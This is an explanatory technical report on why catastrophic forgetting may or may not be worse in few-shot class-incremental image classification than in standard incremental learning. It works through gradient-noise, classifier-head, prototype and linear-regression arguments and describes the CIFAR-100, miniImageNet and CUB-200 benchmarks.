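# Catastrophic forgetting in few-shot class-incremental image classification, and why it is worse than in standard incremental learning

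## What catastrophic forgetting is, and what changes when new classes come with few images

Catastrophic forgetting is a large, fast loss of accuracy on earlier classes after a neural network trains on later ones. After a short round of training on five new kinds of object, a network that recognised sixty may label most images of the original sixty as one of the new five. Most research on the problem in image classification assumes that every new class comes with hundreds of training images. In few-shot class-incremental learning (FSCIL), each new class comes with only a few, usually five. Writers on FSCIL tend to treat this as the harder case. The survey *Latest Advancements Towards Catastrophic Forgetting under Data Scarcity* (Ma'sum, Pratama and Skrjanc, 2025) states without qualification that scarce data make forgetting harder to solve. The claim is plausible, but it conflates several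 different things.

### How an image classifier works

An image classifier has a backbone and a classifier head. The backbone is a stack of layers that respond to visual patterns, and it turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers called its features, $\varphi(x)$. The head holds a list of weights $w_y$ for each class $y$. It computes each class's score, $w_y^\top \varphi(x)$, by multiplying the weights and features entry by entry and adding up the products, then predicts the class with the highest score. An engineer adds a class by adding another list of weights to the head.

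All these weights come from training. A loss function measures how far the scores for a batch of labelled images are from the right answers. The usual choice, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves all of them a small step that way:

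$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step thousands of times. Fine-tuning continues training on a new set of images, updating some or all of the weights. Each update depends only on the images in the current batch, so if none of them shows a cat, nothing in the rule protects the network's ability to recognise cats.

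There is another way to get from features to a class, and much of the few-shot work relies on it. Average the features of a class's $n_y$ training images, and the result is the class's prototype:

$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i=1}^{n_y}\varphi(x_i)$$

The classifier then assigns a new image to the class whose prototype is nearest to the image's features. *iCaRL* (Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2016), an early and widely used method for learning classes in stages, adopted a version of this rule to avoid a mismatch between the head and the backbone. Training fits the head's weights to the current backbone. If later training changes the backbone, the old head weights no longer match the features they receive, and the scores for old classes shift. Prototypes recomputed from stored images change with the backbone. With a frozen backbone, one whose weights stay fixed after the first stage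 of training, the mismatch cannot arise. Adding a class then requires only averaging the features of its images once, with no gradient descent.

### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Two papers from around 1990 drew attention to the effect. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes the better known experiment, by McCloskey and Cohen (1989). They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got all of them right, then trained it on 17 sums involving the number two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material in models of human memory. People forget much more gradually, which is why McCloskey and Cohen called the networks'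 forgetting "catastrophic".

The speed of the loss was a surprise. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024), Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on older ones, but they do not. A network stores everything in one shared set of weights, so a change that helps with new material also alters the response to old material. The same network can learn both sets of material when the training mixes them together, so the forgetting comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

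### Learning classes in stages

In class-incremental learning (CIL), a single classifier learns new classes in successive stages, called sessions, and must choose among all classes seen so far. Rebuffi and colleagues also require that memory and computation grow only very slowly with the number of classes. Without this limit, one could simply keep every image and retrain from scratch each time.

Requiring a single classifier makes the task much harder. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) gives the example of a learner that sees cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later. It must then tell cats from cows, although it never saw the two together in training and isn't told at test time which session an image belongs to.

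Their experiments show that forgetting is severe even when data are plentiful. They split CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, into ten sessions of ten classes, with 500 training images per class. Training on all sessions at once, called joint training, reached 49.78% accuracy over the 100 classes. Training on the sessions one after another, with no protection against forgetting, ended at 7.71%. A network that recognised only the last ten classes, and those fairly well, would score about the same, because those classes make up a tenth of the test images. When the researchers gave each session its own set of outputs and told the network which session a test image came from, the unprotected network reached 61.43%. That test is easier, with ten options instead of a hundred, but the result suggests that the network keeps a good deal of usable information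 about the old classes even when it seems to have lost them.

This report compares the few-shot setting with ample-data CIL, meaning class-incremental learning with hundreds of images for each new class. Forgetting is already almost total in ample-data CIL without measures to prevent it.

### The standard tools against forgetting

Replay mixes stored images of earlier classes, called exemplars, into the training for the new session. This approximates mixed training, which avoids forgetting, but it requires memory and extra computation. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of van de Ven and colleagues (2022), plain replay with 100 stored images per class raised final accuracy from 7.71% to 37.57%.

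Distillation trains the new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. Before the update, the old network processes each training image, and its probabilities $\hat p_k$ for the old classes are stored. A term $-\sum_k \hat p_k \log p_k$ is then added to the loss, and it grows as the new network's probabilities $p_k$ move away from the stored ones. The images can be exemplars or the new session's images, even though the old network was not trained on the new classes. Distillation on new images alone, a method called learning without forgetting, reached 25.57% in the same comparison. *iCaRL*, which combines replay, distillation and the nearest-prototype rule, reached 37.83%.

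Penalties on weight changes work on the network's insides. They leave the weights free to move but charge for movement, and charge most for the weights that mattered most to earlier classes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Class-incremental Learning for Classification and Object Detection*, write the general form as

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i b_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

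where $b_i$ estimates the importance of weight $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the overall strictness. Two well-known versions, elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence, reached only 8.24% and 8.10% on CIFAR-100, barely above no protection at all. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) suspect that such penalties preserve what the network knew about cats versus dogs and let it learn cows versus horses, but give it no occasion to compare cats with cows.

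Freezing is the extreme case of the penalty, in which some weights cannot change at all. In that CIFAR-100 comparison, every method's convolutional layers, which extract visual patterns, were pretrained on a similar dataset and then frozen. This worked at least as well as letting them keep training. The collapse to 7.71% therefore happened in the few layers above them, which shows that freezing part of a network does not protect the rest.

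If every $b_i$ in the penalty formula is zero, the network adapts freely to the new classes but forgets the old ones. If every $b_i$ is infinite, the network keeps its old weights exactly but cannot adapt to the new classes, a failure that Zhang and colleagues call intransigence. Researchers call this trade-off the stability-plasticity dilemma. Because a network can avoid forgetting by learning nothing new, a low rate of forgetting is not enough to show that a method works.

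### The few-shot version

*Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Tao, Hong and colleagues, 2020) defined the setting that later work follows. Its motivating example is a photo album on a phone. The manufacturer trains the classifier on many images, and the owner then wants to add their own categories but will label only a few pictures for each.

The network receives a sequence of labelled training sets $D^{(1)}, D^{(2)}, \ldots$ whose class sets $L^{(1)}, L^{(2)}, \ldots$ do not overlap. The first training stage, the base session, has many classes (the base classes) and ample images. Every later stage is a few-shot session. An N-way K-shot session adds N new classes with K training images each. Only $D^{(t)}$ is available during session $t$. After that session, a single classifier must label test images from all the classes in $L^{(1)}, \ldots, L^{(t)}$. The session accuracy is the share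 of these images it labels correctly.

Zhang and colleagues note that some methods keep a few old images for replay or distillation, so in practice the rule about data means only that the complete earlier training sets are unavailable. They also distinguish FSCIL from ordinary few-shot learning, in which a network also learns new classes from a few images but is tested only on those classes. A network can do very well on that test even if it has forgotten every base class.

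On CIFAR-100, one of the three datasets that Tao and colleagues used, the base session has 30,000 training images, 500 for each of 60 classes. Eight 5-way 5-shot sessions follow, each adding five classes with five images per class. Each session therefore has 25 images, compared with 2,500 if the new classes also had 500 images each. The final test covers all 100 classes, but the 40 added after the base session have only 200 of the 30,200 training images, or about 0.7%.

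The training schedule also differs between the base session and the few-shot sessions. In the base session, Tao and colleagues trained for 50 epochs in batches of 128, making nearly 12,000 weight updates, and lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001. In each few-shot session on CIFAR-100, they trained for 100 epochs with all 25 images in one batch, making only 100 updates. But they raised the learning rate back to 0.1, a hundred times its value at the end of base training. Some of the damage from fine-tuning in this setting could therefore come from the large steps as much as from the small number of images.

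Tao and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on so few images can make the network forget the old classes and overfit the new ones. An overfitted network fits its five training images of a class perfectly but fails on other images of that class. If all five images of a cup show it on a wooden table, the network may rely on the wood as much as on the cup to recognize the class.

Both dangers lower session accuracy. Adding classes also lowers it, even without any failure of memory or learning, because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among 60. A fall in accuracy over the sessions therefore doesn't measure forgetting alone, although papers often present it as if it did.

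The most common response is to freeze the backbone after the base session and represent each new class by its prototype. *Alleviating Regional Shortcuts for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) still describes this strategy as common, and as simple but dependable. But the features come from training on base classes alone, and the network misclassifies many images of new classes as base classes.

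### Three senses in which forgetting could be worse

The simplest meaning of "worse" is that, under the same training, a network loses more accuracy on its base classes when each new class comes with five images than when it comes with 500. This is not obviously true, because a session with 2,500 images involves many more updates per pass through the data than a session with 25, and more updates give the weights more opportunity to move away from their values after the base session. The comparison also depends on whether "the same training" means the same number of passes or the same number of updates.

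Fine-tuning may also improve accuracy on the new classes less when they come with few images. Suppose that it lowers accuracy on the base classes by ten percentage points whether each new class has 500 images or five. With 500, the network may learn to recognise the new classes reliably, but with five, it may fit the training images and still recognise other images of those classes poorly. The overall result would then be worse with few images even if the network forgot the same amount, or somewhat less.

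Finally, fewer remedies may work. Tao and colleagues argue that learning from a handful of images takes a larger learning rate and produces stronger gradients, which makes it hard for distillation to keep the old outputs stable. Without exemplars, distillation can also compare old and new outputs on only 25 images. Methods that correct a network's bias towards recent classes after training need a sizeable set of held-out images to estimate the correction, and a class with five images has none to spare. Ma'sum and colleagues rule out replay because it might end up storing every few-shot image. That objection is more about the rules of the task than about the technique, since 200 small photographs take little storage and exemplars of the base classes could still help. They also point out that even joint training falls short in this setting. Joint training learns all the classes at once, so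 its shortfall must come from scarce and imbalanced data, and a method that eliminated forgetting would still have that problem to solve.

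## Mathematical reasons why few images can do more damage

Suppose two copies of a network finish the base session with identical weights. One copy then trains on 25 images of five new classes and the other on 2,500 images of the same five, with the same learning rate and number of updates. Sampling error is a reason to expect the first copy to lose more accuracy on the base classes. Other common arguments explain poor results on the new classes, or forgetting in general, but not why training on fewer images would cause more forgetting. There is also an argument that the first copy should forget less.

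### Noisy updates

After the base session, the weights $\theta_0$ lie near a minimum of the base loss, the average loss over images of the base classes. The slope there is close to zero, so the cost of a small move $\delta$ depends on the curvature:

$$L_{\text{base}}(\theta_0+\delta)-L_{\text{base}}(\theta_0)\approx \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the base loss. A parameter change of a given size raises this loss more along directions of high curvature, which is why some methods look for flat minima during base training.

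What follows is an illustration, with assumptions that real training meets only roughly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the new classes' loss averaged over every image those classes could produce. The network has only $n$ of those images, and their average gradient is $\hat g = g + e$. The error $e$ averages zero and has covariance $\Sigma/n$, where $\Sigma$ describes how much the gradient varies from one image to the next. Assume that the gradient stays about the same over a short run of $T$ steps of size $\eta$, all on the same $n$ images. The total move is then $\delta=-\eta T\hat g$, and its expected cost to the base classes is

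$$\tfrac12\,\eta^2T^2\left(g^\top H g+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)}{n}\right)$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The term $g^\top Hg$ is the price of moving in a direction that really helps with the new classes, and it does not depend on $n$. The other term is the price of sampling error, and it is 100 times larger with 25 images than with 2,500.

To first order, this extra damage does not improve learning of the new classes on average. The move lowers the true loss on those classes by $\eta T g^\top\hat g$, which averages $\eta T\lVert g\rVert^2$, the same as it would without the error in $\hat g$. Part of the damage to the base classes therefore comes from fitting chance features of the 25 training images.

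The effect of having few images depends on how the two terms compare. If $g^\top Hg=1$ and $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)=100$, the bracket equals 5 with 25 images and 1.04 with 2,500, so the few-shot session does almost five times as much damage. If $\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)=1$, the values are 1.04 and 1.0004, and the number of images hardly matters. The algebra does not show which case is closer to a real network.

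The argument depends on reusing the same images. If each of 100 steps used 25 fresh images, the errors would partly cancel, and the noise term would equal the one for 2,500 images. Tao and colleagues reuse one batch for all 100 steps of a few-shot session, so the same error pushes the weights in the same direction at each step.

The closest theorem comes from Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2025), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*. They study a network with one hidden layer that learns a series of two-class problems by gradient descent, with $T$ steps for each. The data are artificial clusters of points, and the clusters of different problems lie in perpendicular directions. They bound the rise in training loss on an early problem after $J$ later ones. The bound is a sum of three terms, and one of them is proportional to

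$$\frac{\eta T\sqrt{J}}{d\sqrt n}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $n$ is the number of samples in each *later* problem. A hundredfold increase in later data shrinks this term tenfold. Neither of the other two terms contains $n$, so more data alone cannot remove forgetting. The rate is $1/\sqrt n$ instead of the $1/n$ of the illustration because their loss changes in proportion to the size of the move, whereas near a minimum it changes with the square.

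Their experiments also support the noise argument. On pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, they fixed the first problem at 50 images and varied the number for the second. More images in the second problem generally meant a smaller rise in loss on the first, averaged over 15 runs. With six artificial problems, forgetting fell as the sample size rose from 200 to 2,000, and it grew when they doubled the number of steps. However, this support comes from an easier setting. Each problem has only two classes, the theorem requires a sample size that grows with the square of the input dimension, and it covers only very wide networks whose weights barely change.

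Taheri and colleagues also bound the gap between training and test loss on an old problem after later training. That bound shrinks as $1/n$, where $n$ is now the number of samples in the *old* problem. If something similar holds in FSCIL, the bound is much looser for classes from early few-shot sessions than for base classes, since each few-shot class has five training images instead of 500.

In very wide networks, adding a uniform penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{old}}\rVert^2$ to reduce forgetting has the same effect as taking smaller steps. With $\eta\lambda=0.01$, for instance, 100 penalised steps move the weights about as far as 63 ordinary ones. The penalty shrinks the useful and noisy parts of the move by the same factor, so it cannot filter out the noise. This result does not cover penalties that weight each parameter by its importance, such as elastic weight consolidation.

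### The classifier head

The noise argument treats all weights alike. In the classifier head, the gradient has a simple form that shows how new images overwrite old classes. With $s_c=w_c^\top\varphi(x)$ as the score of class $c$ and $p_c=e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ as its probability, the cross-entropy loss for an image of class $y$ is

$$\ell=-\log p_y=-s_y+\log\sum_j e^{s_j}$$

Differentiating with respect to $s_c$ gives $p_c$, minus one if $c$ is the correct class. Since $s_c$ depends on $w_c$ through the features, the chain rule gives

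$$\nabla_{w_c}\ell=\big(p_c-\mathbf 1[y=c]\big)\,\varphi(x)$$

where $\mathbf 1[y=c]$ is one when $c$ is the correct class and zero otherwise. Gradient descent moves $w_c$ the opposite way. An image of class $c$ therefore pulls $w_c$ towards its features, and an image of any other class pushes $w_c$ away from its features, in proportion to $p_c$. In joint training the pulls and pushes settle into a balance.

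When a session has no old images, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of each old class $c$ is $p_c$, the probability the model assigns to that class. This is always positive, so every training step on a new image $x$ lowers the old classes' scores for that image. The same step changes the score of class $c$ on an old image $x'$ by $-\eta\,p_c\,\varphi(x)^\top\varphi(x')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\varphi$ gives an image's features. Many networks replace negative features with zero, so this product of features cannot be negative, and the old class's score falls on its own images too.

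Suppose the old network gives a new image $p_{\text{cat}}=0.6$ and a probability of 0.01 for its correct new class. Let the image features have length one, let their dot product with the features of a real cat image be 0.5, and let the learning rate be $\eta=0.1$. One training step on the new image then lowers the real cat image's cat score by 0.03 and raises its score for the new class by about 0.05. If the probabilities stayed at their starting values, a two-point lead for "cat" would vanish in about 25 such steps. The reversal takes longer than that because the updates shrink as the network fits the new image.

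The average push per step is the same whether the session has 25 images or 2,500. This is consistent with the almost total forgetting that van de Ven and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 with 500 images per class. The argument therefore explains why forgetting is catastrophic without old images, but not, by itself, why it should be worse with five images per class.

The larger learning rate that Tao and colleagues call for could help explain why few images do more damage. In the noise formula, a tenfold larger $\eta$ at the same $T$ multiplies the damage by 100. But they state the need for a larger rate without deriving it, and the number of steps may explain that need better than the number of images. Their 100 passes over a few-shot session give 100 steps, whereas 100 passes over 2,500 images in batches of 128 would give 2,000. A high learning rate partly makes up for having so few steps.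 The distance travelled under a steady gradient is proportional to $\eta T$, which is 10 in the few-shot session at a rate of 0.1 and would be 20 in the 2,500-image session even at a rate of 0.01.

Large learning rates are not always necessary, either. On CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, Tao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 in the few-shot sessions. The competing methods did much worse there at their original learning rates, and careful tuning raised their accuracies by 2 to 8.7 percentage points. Some of the damage that seems to come from having few images is therefore due to a poorly chosen learning rate.

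Having few images can also shorten the push on the old classes. A network can quickly raise the correct probability to nearly one on all 25 images, which brings every old $p_c$ close to zero and nearly stops the push. Fitting 2,500 varied images takes much longer, and the push continues to harm the old classes during that time.

### Noisy prototypes

Freezing the backbone and classifying with prototypes avoids both problems, because no gradient step changes the features or prototypes of old classes. Having few images still causes a different problem.

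Let the features of a class have true mean $m$ and covariance $S$, so that $\operatorname{tr}S$ is the average squared distance between an image and the true mean. A prototype made from $K$ images misses $m$ by an error with covariance $S/K$. A new test image deviates from $m$ independently of that error, so the two squared distances add up, and the expected squared distance from the image to its own prototype is

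$$\operatorname{tr}S\left(1+\frac1K\right)$$

In this example, $\operatorname{tr}S=1$ for every class, the means of a base class and a new class are at a squared distance of 0.3, and the base prototype comes from 500 images. The table gives average squared distances.

| Images behind the new prototype | Test image | To its own prototype | To the other prototype | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | new class | 1.200 | 1.302 | 0.102 |
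| 5 | base class | 1.002 | 1.500 | 0.498 |
| 500 | new class | 1.002 | 1.302 | 0.300 |
| 500 | base class | 1.002 | 1.302 | 0.300 |

The error in the new prototype adds 0.2 to its distance from every image, whichever class the image belongs to. This makes new-class images more likely to be misclassified as the base class, and base-class images less likely to be misclassified as the new one. With three or fewer training images, the average new-class image is closer to the base prototype than to the prototype of its own class.

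Converting margins into error rates requires a further assumption about how the features vary. If they follow a normal distribution with equal variance in 20 directions, about 37% of new-class images are closer to the base prototype when $K=5$, while about 6% of base-class images are closer to the new one. When each prototype is computed from 500 images, both error rates are 11%. Classifiers that compare angles instead of distances have the same bias, because estimation error lengthens the prototype without bringing it closer to the images of its class.

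Ma'sum and colleagues call this misplacement prototype bias and sort the proposed corrections into four kinds: a suitable loss function, artificial extra prototypes, calibration without training, and small trainable networks. They also argue that prototypes reduce forgetting because later sessions do not change them. The arithmetic supports this, and in this model, replacing 500 images of the new class with five even improves accuracy on the base class. Only the new class loses accuracy, so the loss is a failure to learn that class, not forgetting, although both lower session accuracy.

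### What the approximation-risk analysis bounds

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *On the Approximation Risk of Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, derive a similar division in a more general way. They split the performance gap on a new session between a trained FSCIL network and the best possible network of the same type into two risks. The transfer risk is the error that remains when a classifier for the new classes alone uses features learned mainly from the base classes. The consistency risk is the error that appears when the classifiers for base and new classes must compete. Their theory assumes that all sessions draw their images from the same overall distribution and that some network of the chosen type represents the true mapping from images to classes exactly.

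Their bound on the transfer risk contains several terms that shrink with the number of base images $N$, mostly as $1/\sqrt N$. It also contains

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of images in the new session, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and the bound holds with probability $1-2\delta$. For $\delta=0.05$, this term is $0.38B$ with 25 images and $0.04B$ with 2,500. No amount of base data reduces it. Wang and colleagues nevertheless leave it out of their headline formula, keep only the $1/\sqrt N$ dependence, and conclude that more base data could in theory make the transfer risk negligible. Their own theorem does not support that when $M$ stays at 25, although their experiments do show that final accuracy rises with the number of images per base class.

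The bound on the consistency risk contains no $M$ at all. With $C_0$ base classes and $C_t$ new ones, it is

$$\log\left(1+\frac{C_0}{C_t}v_t\right)+\gamma\log\left(1+\frac{C_t}{C_0}v_0\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the base classes count. The quantity $v_t$ grows when new-class images give high scores to base classes, and $v_0$ grows when base-class images give high scores to new ones. For 60 base classes and five new ones, with $v_t=v_0=1$, the new-class part is 2.56 and the base-class part, before weighting by $\gamma$, is 0.08. Having twelve times as many classes on one side makes competition much more dangerous for the new classes than for the base classes.

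Wang and colleagues present a low consistency risk as protection against catastrophic forgetting. But their definition compares the base classifier alone with the base and new classifiers together, using the same backbone and base weights. It therefore measures the added difficulty of choosing among more classes, not the overwriting of old weights. Scarce images can raise this risk only by worsening the classification scores.

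One of their experiments touches on overwriting. On CUB-200, they kept a large pre-trained backbone frozen during the few-shot sessions and varied how they treated the base classes' part of the head. Fine-tuning that part in each session ended at 38.01% accuracy over all 200 classes, and freezing it ended at 52.41%. A third version, which trained the classifiers for base and new classes separately and then combined them, reached 70.97%. These results are consistent with the head suppressing old classes. However, the test is not clean, because the three versions already differed after the base session, at 64.42%, 82.71% and 87.05% respectively. Relative to those starting points, accuracy fell by 41% with fine-tuning and 37% with freezing, a much smaller difference than the gap in final accuracy.

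### Fewer images change fewer directions

One argument that few images should cause *less* forgetting uses a linear model, which predicts $w^\top x$ from an input $x$. With squared error, the gradient on one image is a multiple of $x$. However long training lasts, the change in $w$ is a linear combination of the training inputs, so $n$ images can change $w$ in at most $n$ independent directions. If $w$ has 512 weights, 25 images can change it in at most about 5% of the directions, leaving the rest unchanged, while 2,500 images can change it in all of them.

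Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, build a theory on this fact. They train a linear model to convergence on one regression task after another, and they assume that a single set of weights $w^\star$ would fit every task perfectly. Learning task $t$ then multiplies the remaining error by a projection:

$$w_t-w^\star=P_t\,(w_{t-1}-w^\star)$$

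The matrix $P_t$ removes the error along the inputs of task $t$ and does not change the error in any perpendicular direction. The model never moves further from $w^\star$, but it can still forget earlier tasks.

Two tasks with one input each can show how this happens. Let $w^\star=(1,1)$, and let the first task's input be $(1,0)$ with target 1, so training from zero gives $w=(1,0)$. The second task's input is 45 degrees away, at $(0.71, 0.71)$, with target 1.41. Fitting it moves the weights to $(1.5, 0.5)$, which raises the prediction for the first input from 1 to 1.5. The first prediction would have stayed correct if the second input had pointed in the same direction as the first or at right angles to it. Evron and colleagues prove more generally that, for two tasks, forgetting is zero for every choice of targets only if all the angles between the tasks' inputs are 0 or 90 degrees.

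A small sample therefore limits how many directions change but does not make those changes harmless. Evron and colleagues also construct sequences in which a model that sees each task once ends up forgetting almost everything. For tasks that recur in random order, they prove that expected forgetting after $k$ sessions is at most $9(d-r)/k$, where $d$ is the number of weights and $r$ is the average number of independent inputs per task. This bound shrinks with more data per task because each visit then determines more of the shared solution. For 512 weights, it is $4{,}383/k$ with 25 independent inputs and $108/k$ with 500. Forgetting cannot exceed one in their units, so both bounds are too loose to limit it over the nine or eleven sessions of a typical FSCIL test.

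Newer theorems remove sample size from the bound. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves a bound that shrinks as $1/k^{1/4}$, where $k$ is the number of sessions, and does not depend on the number of weights, independent inputs or tasks. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) improves the rate to $1/k$, again with no explicit term for sample size. Both results are upper bounds for tasks that arrive in random order and share a perfect solution, so sample size could still matter in any particular sequence.

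An exact formula is more informative, and Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, give one. Their tasks can have different best weights, $w_1^\star$ and $w_2^\star$, and noisy targets with variance $\sigma^2$. Inputs are random and spread evenly over all directions. For two tasks with $n$ images each and $d\ge n+2$ weights, the expected increase in error on the first task is

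$$-\frac nd\left(1-\frac nd\right)\lVert w_1^\star\rVert^2+\frac nd\lVert w_2^\star-w_1^\star\rVert^2+\frac{n\,(1-n/d)\,\sigma^2}{d-n-1}$$

The negative term appears because the first task also has only $n$ images, so the model learns it incompletely and has less to forget. This does not apply to FSCIL, where the base session has plenty of data.

The same calculation adapts easily to that case. Suppose that the base session has found $w_1^\star$ exactly, and write $D=\lVert w_2^\star-w_1^\star\rVert^2$ for the difference between the tasks. The increase in error on the old task becomes

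$$\frac nd D+\frac{n\sigma^2}{d-n-1}$$

and the error that remains on the new task is $(1-n/d)D$ plus the same noise term. Once $n$ exceeds $d+1$, the model has more images than weights. It forgets the whole of $D$, and the noise term becomes $d\sigma^2/(n-d-1)$. The next table is an illustration with $d=512$, $D=1$ and $\sigma^2=0.1$. Before the new session, the error is 0 on the old task and 1 on the new one.

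| Images in the new session | Error on the old task | Error on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| 250 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 5.52 | 4.57 |
| 2,500 | 1.03 | 0.03 |

With 25 images, the model learns and forgets very little. With 2,500, it learns the new task almost perfectly but loses the old one. Forgetting is worst in between, at 500 images, where the model has barely enough weights to reproduce the noisy targets and needs extreme weights to do it. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2025) proves that a linear model trained on two tasks in sequence keeps a low error on the first, without any protective measure, if it has enough weights relative to the data. For a network of fixed size, fewer images means more weights per image.

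The low figure for 25 images is consistent with the noise argument because the two describe different stages of training. In the same linear model with noise-free targets, a very short run does about 18 times more damage to the old task with 25 images than a run of equal length does with 2,500, because 25 images give a poor estimate of the gradient. But the model finishes fitting 25 images much sooner, and then the gradient disappears. At convergence, training on 25 images has done only about a twentieth of the damage done by training on 2,500. Which comparison applies to a real network depends on when training stops.

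There are good reasons not to apply the 5% figure to image classifiers. Eight sessions of 25 images each, with features in random directions, would leave only about 67% of a linear model's original solution untouched. Real image features also aren't spread evenly over all directions. When no feature is negative, the features of all images share a large common component, and a change along that direction affects every class. A deep backbone is also nonlinear, so the directions in which 25 images can change the model shift during training.

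### More images usually mean more steps

The two settings also differ in the number of updates, a difference that training to convergence hides. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, study learners that go through each task's data once, so that every extra image adds to the training. They derive upper bounds on forgetting for convex losses, which have no local minima worse than the global minimum. When the loss curves upwards at or above some minimum rate in every direction, the term of the bound that depends on differences between tasks shrinks as $n$ grows, but a noise term grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually dominates. For convex losses in general, $n$ appears only in a noise term that increases with it.

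They tested the trend with a small network on six tasks of ten CIFAR-100 classes each. By the end, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 18.0 percentage points with 1,500 images per task, 24.8 with 2,500, and 25.3 with 5,000. Final accuracy also fell, from 44.4% to 39.5%. On versions of MNIST with scrambled pixels, average accuracy on earlier tasks rose by 3.0 points with 1,500 images but fell by 15.6 with 5,000. Forgetting therefore increased with the amount of data, the opposite of what Taheri and colleagues found.

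The disagreement comes from the design of the experiments. Taheri and colleagues hold the number of steps fixed, whereas Cao and colleagues let it grow with the data. The noise formula covers both cases. At fixed $T$, its cost falls as $n$ grows. In a single pass with batches of size $b$, $T$ equals $n/b$, and the cost becomes

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2b^2}\left(n^2\,g^\top Hg+n\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma)\right)$$

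which rises with $n$ and has a noise part proportional to $n$, as in the bounds of Cao and colleagues. With the earlier values of 1 and 100 and batches of 25, a single pass over 25 images is one step, and its cost is 5 in units of $\eta^2/2$. A single pass over 2,500 images takes 100 steps and costs 10,400. The second figure is too high for a real network, whose gradient would shrink along the way, but the direction of the effect is clear.

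The smallest tasks in the experiments of Cao and colleagues have 150 images per class, far more than in few-shot learning. The experiments also change the amount of data in every task at once. With more images, the network probably learns the early tasks better and so has more to forget.

### What to expect in experiments

Whether fewer images cause more forgetting should depend on what the experimenter holds constant. If every run uses the same learning rate and the same small number of updates, base classes should lose more accuracy when there are fewer new images. The difference should shrink, and may reverse, if every run instead makes the same number of passes through the data or trains to convergence. Readers cannot distinguish these cases when an experiment varies the number of images without reporting the number of updates.

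In both few-shot and standard incremental learning, halving the learning rate for the same number of steps should cut the rise in base loss to about a quarter, as long as the weights stay near the base minimum. Replaying even a few old images should also help more than their number suggests, because it restores the upward pull on the old classes' scores.

A head fine-tuned without old images should mislabel old images as new classes, whether the session has five images per class or 500. A frozen backbone with prototypes should make the opposite error, labeling new images as base classes. This error should decrease quickly with more images, because the handicap falls from $\operatorname{tr}S$ with one image to a fifth of that with five and a twentieth with 20. Base accuracy should meanwhile hold steady or fall slightly, because the more accurate new prototypes may also be the closest match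 for some base images. Testing any of these predictions requires separate accuracy figures for base and new classes.

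## The standard benchmarks and how forgetting is measured on them

Most FSCIL experiments use the same three image datasets, and most report one accuracy per session, measured over base and new classes together. This accuracy drops from session to session in nearly every published table. Forgetting causes some of the drop, but more of it usually comes from new classes that the network never learned well.

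### The three benchmarks

Tao and colleagues set up all three benchmarks, and later work has mostly kept their arrangement. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects. miniImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection often used to pre-train networks. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) list the image counts in *Rethinking Few-shot Class-incremental Learning*.

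| | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 84 × 84 | 224 × 224 |
| Training images available | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5,994 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,794 |
| Base classes | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Training images per base class | 500 | 500 | about 30 |
| Few-shot sessions | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Type of session | 5-way 5-shot | 5-way 5-shot | 10-way 5-shot |
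| Few-shot training images in total | 200 | 200 | 500 |

Researchers draw the five training images of each new class at random from the full training set. They keep the whole test set, so on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet they test the network on 100 images of each new class after training it on five.

CUB-200 is a weaker test of the effect of scarce data than CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet. A base class in CUB-200 has only about six times as many training images as a new class, compared with 100 times in the other two. Researchers also usually start the base session on CUB-200 from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, whereas they train from scratch on the other two.

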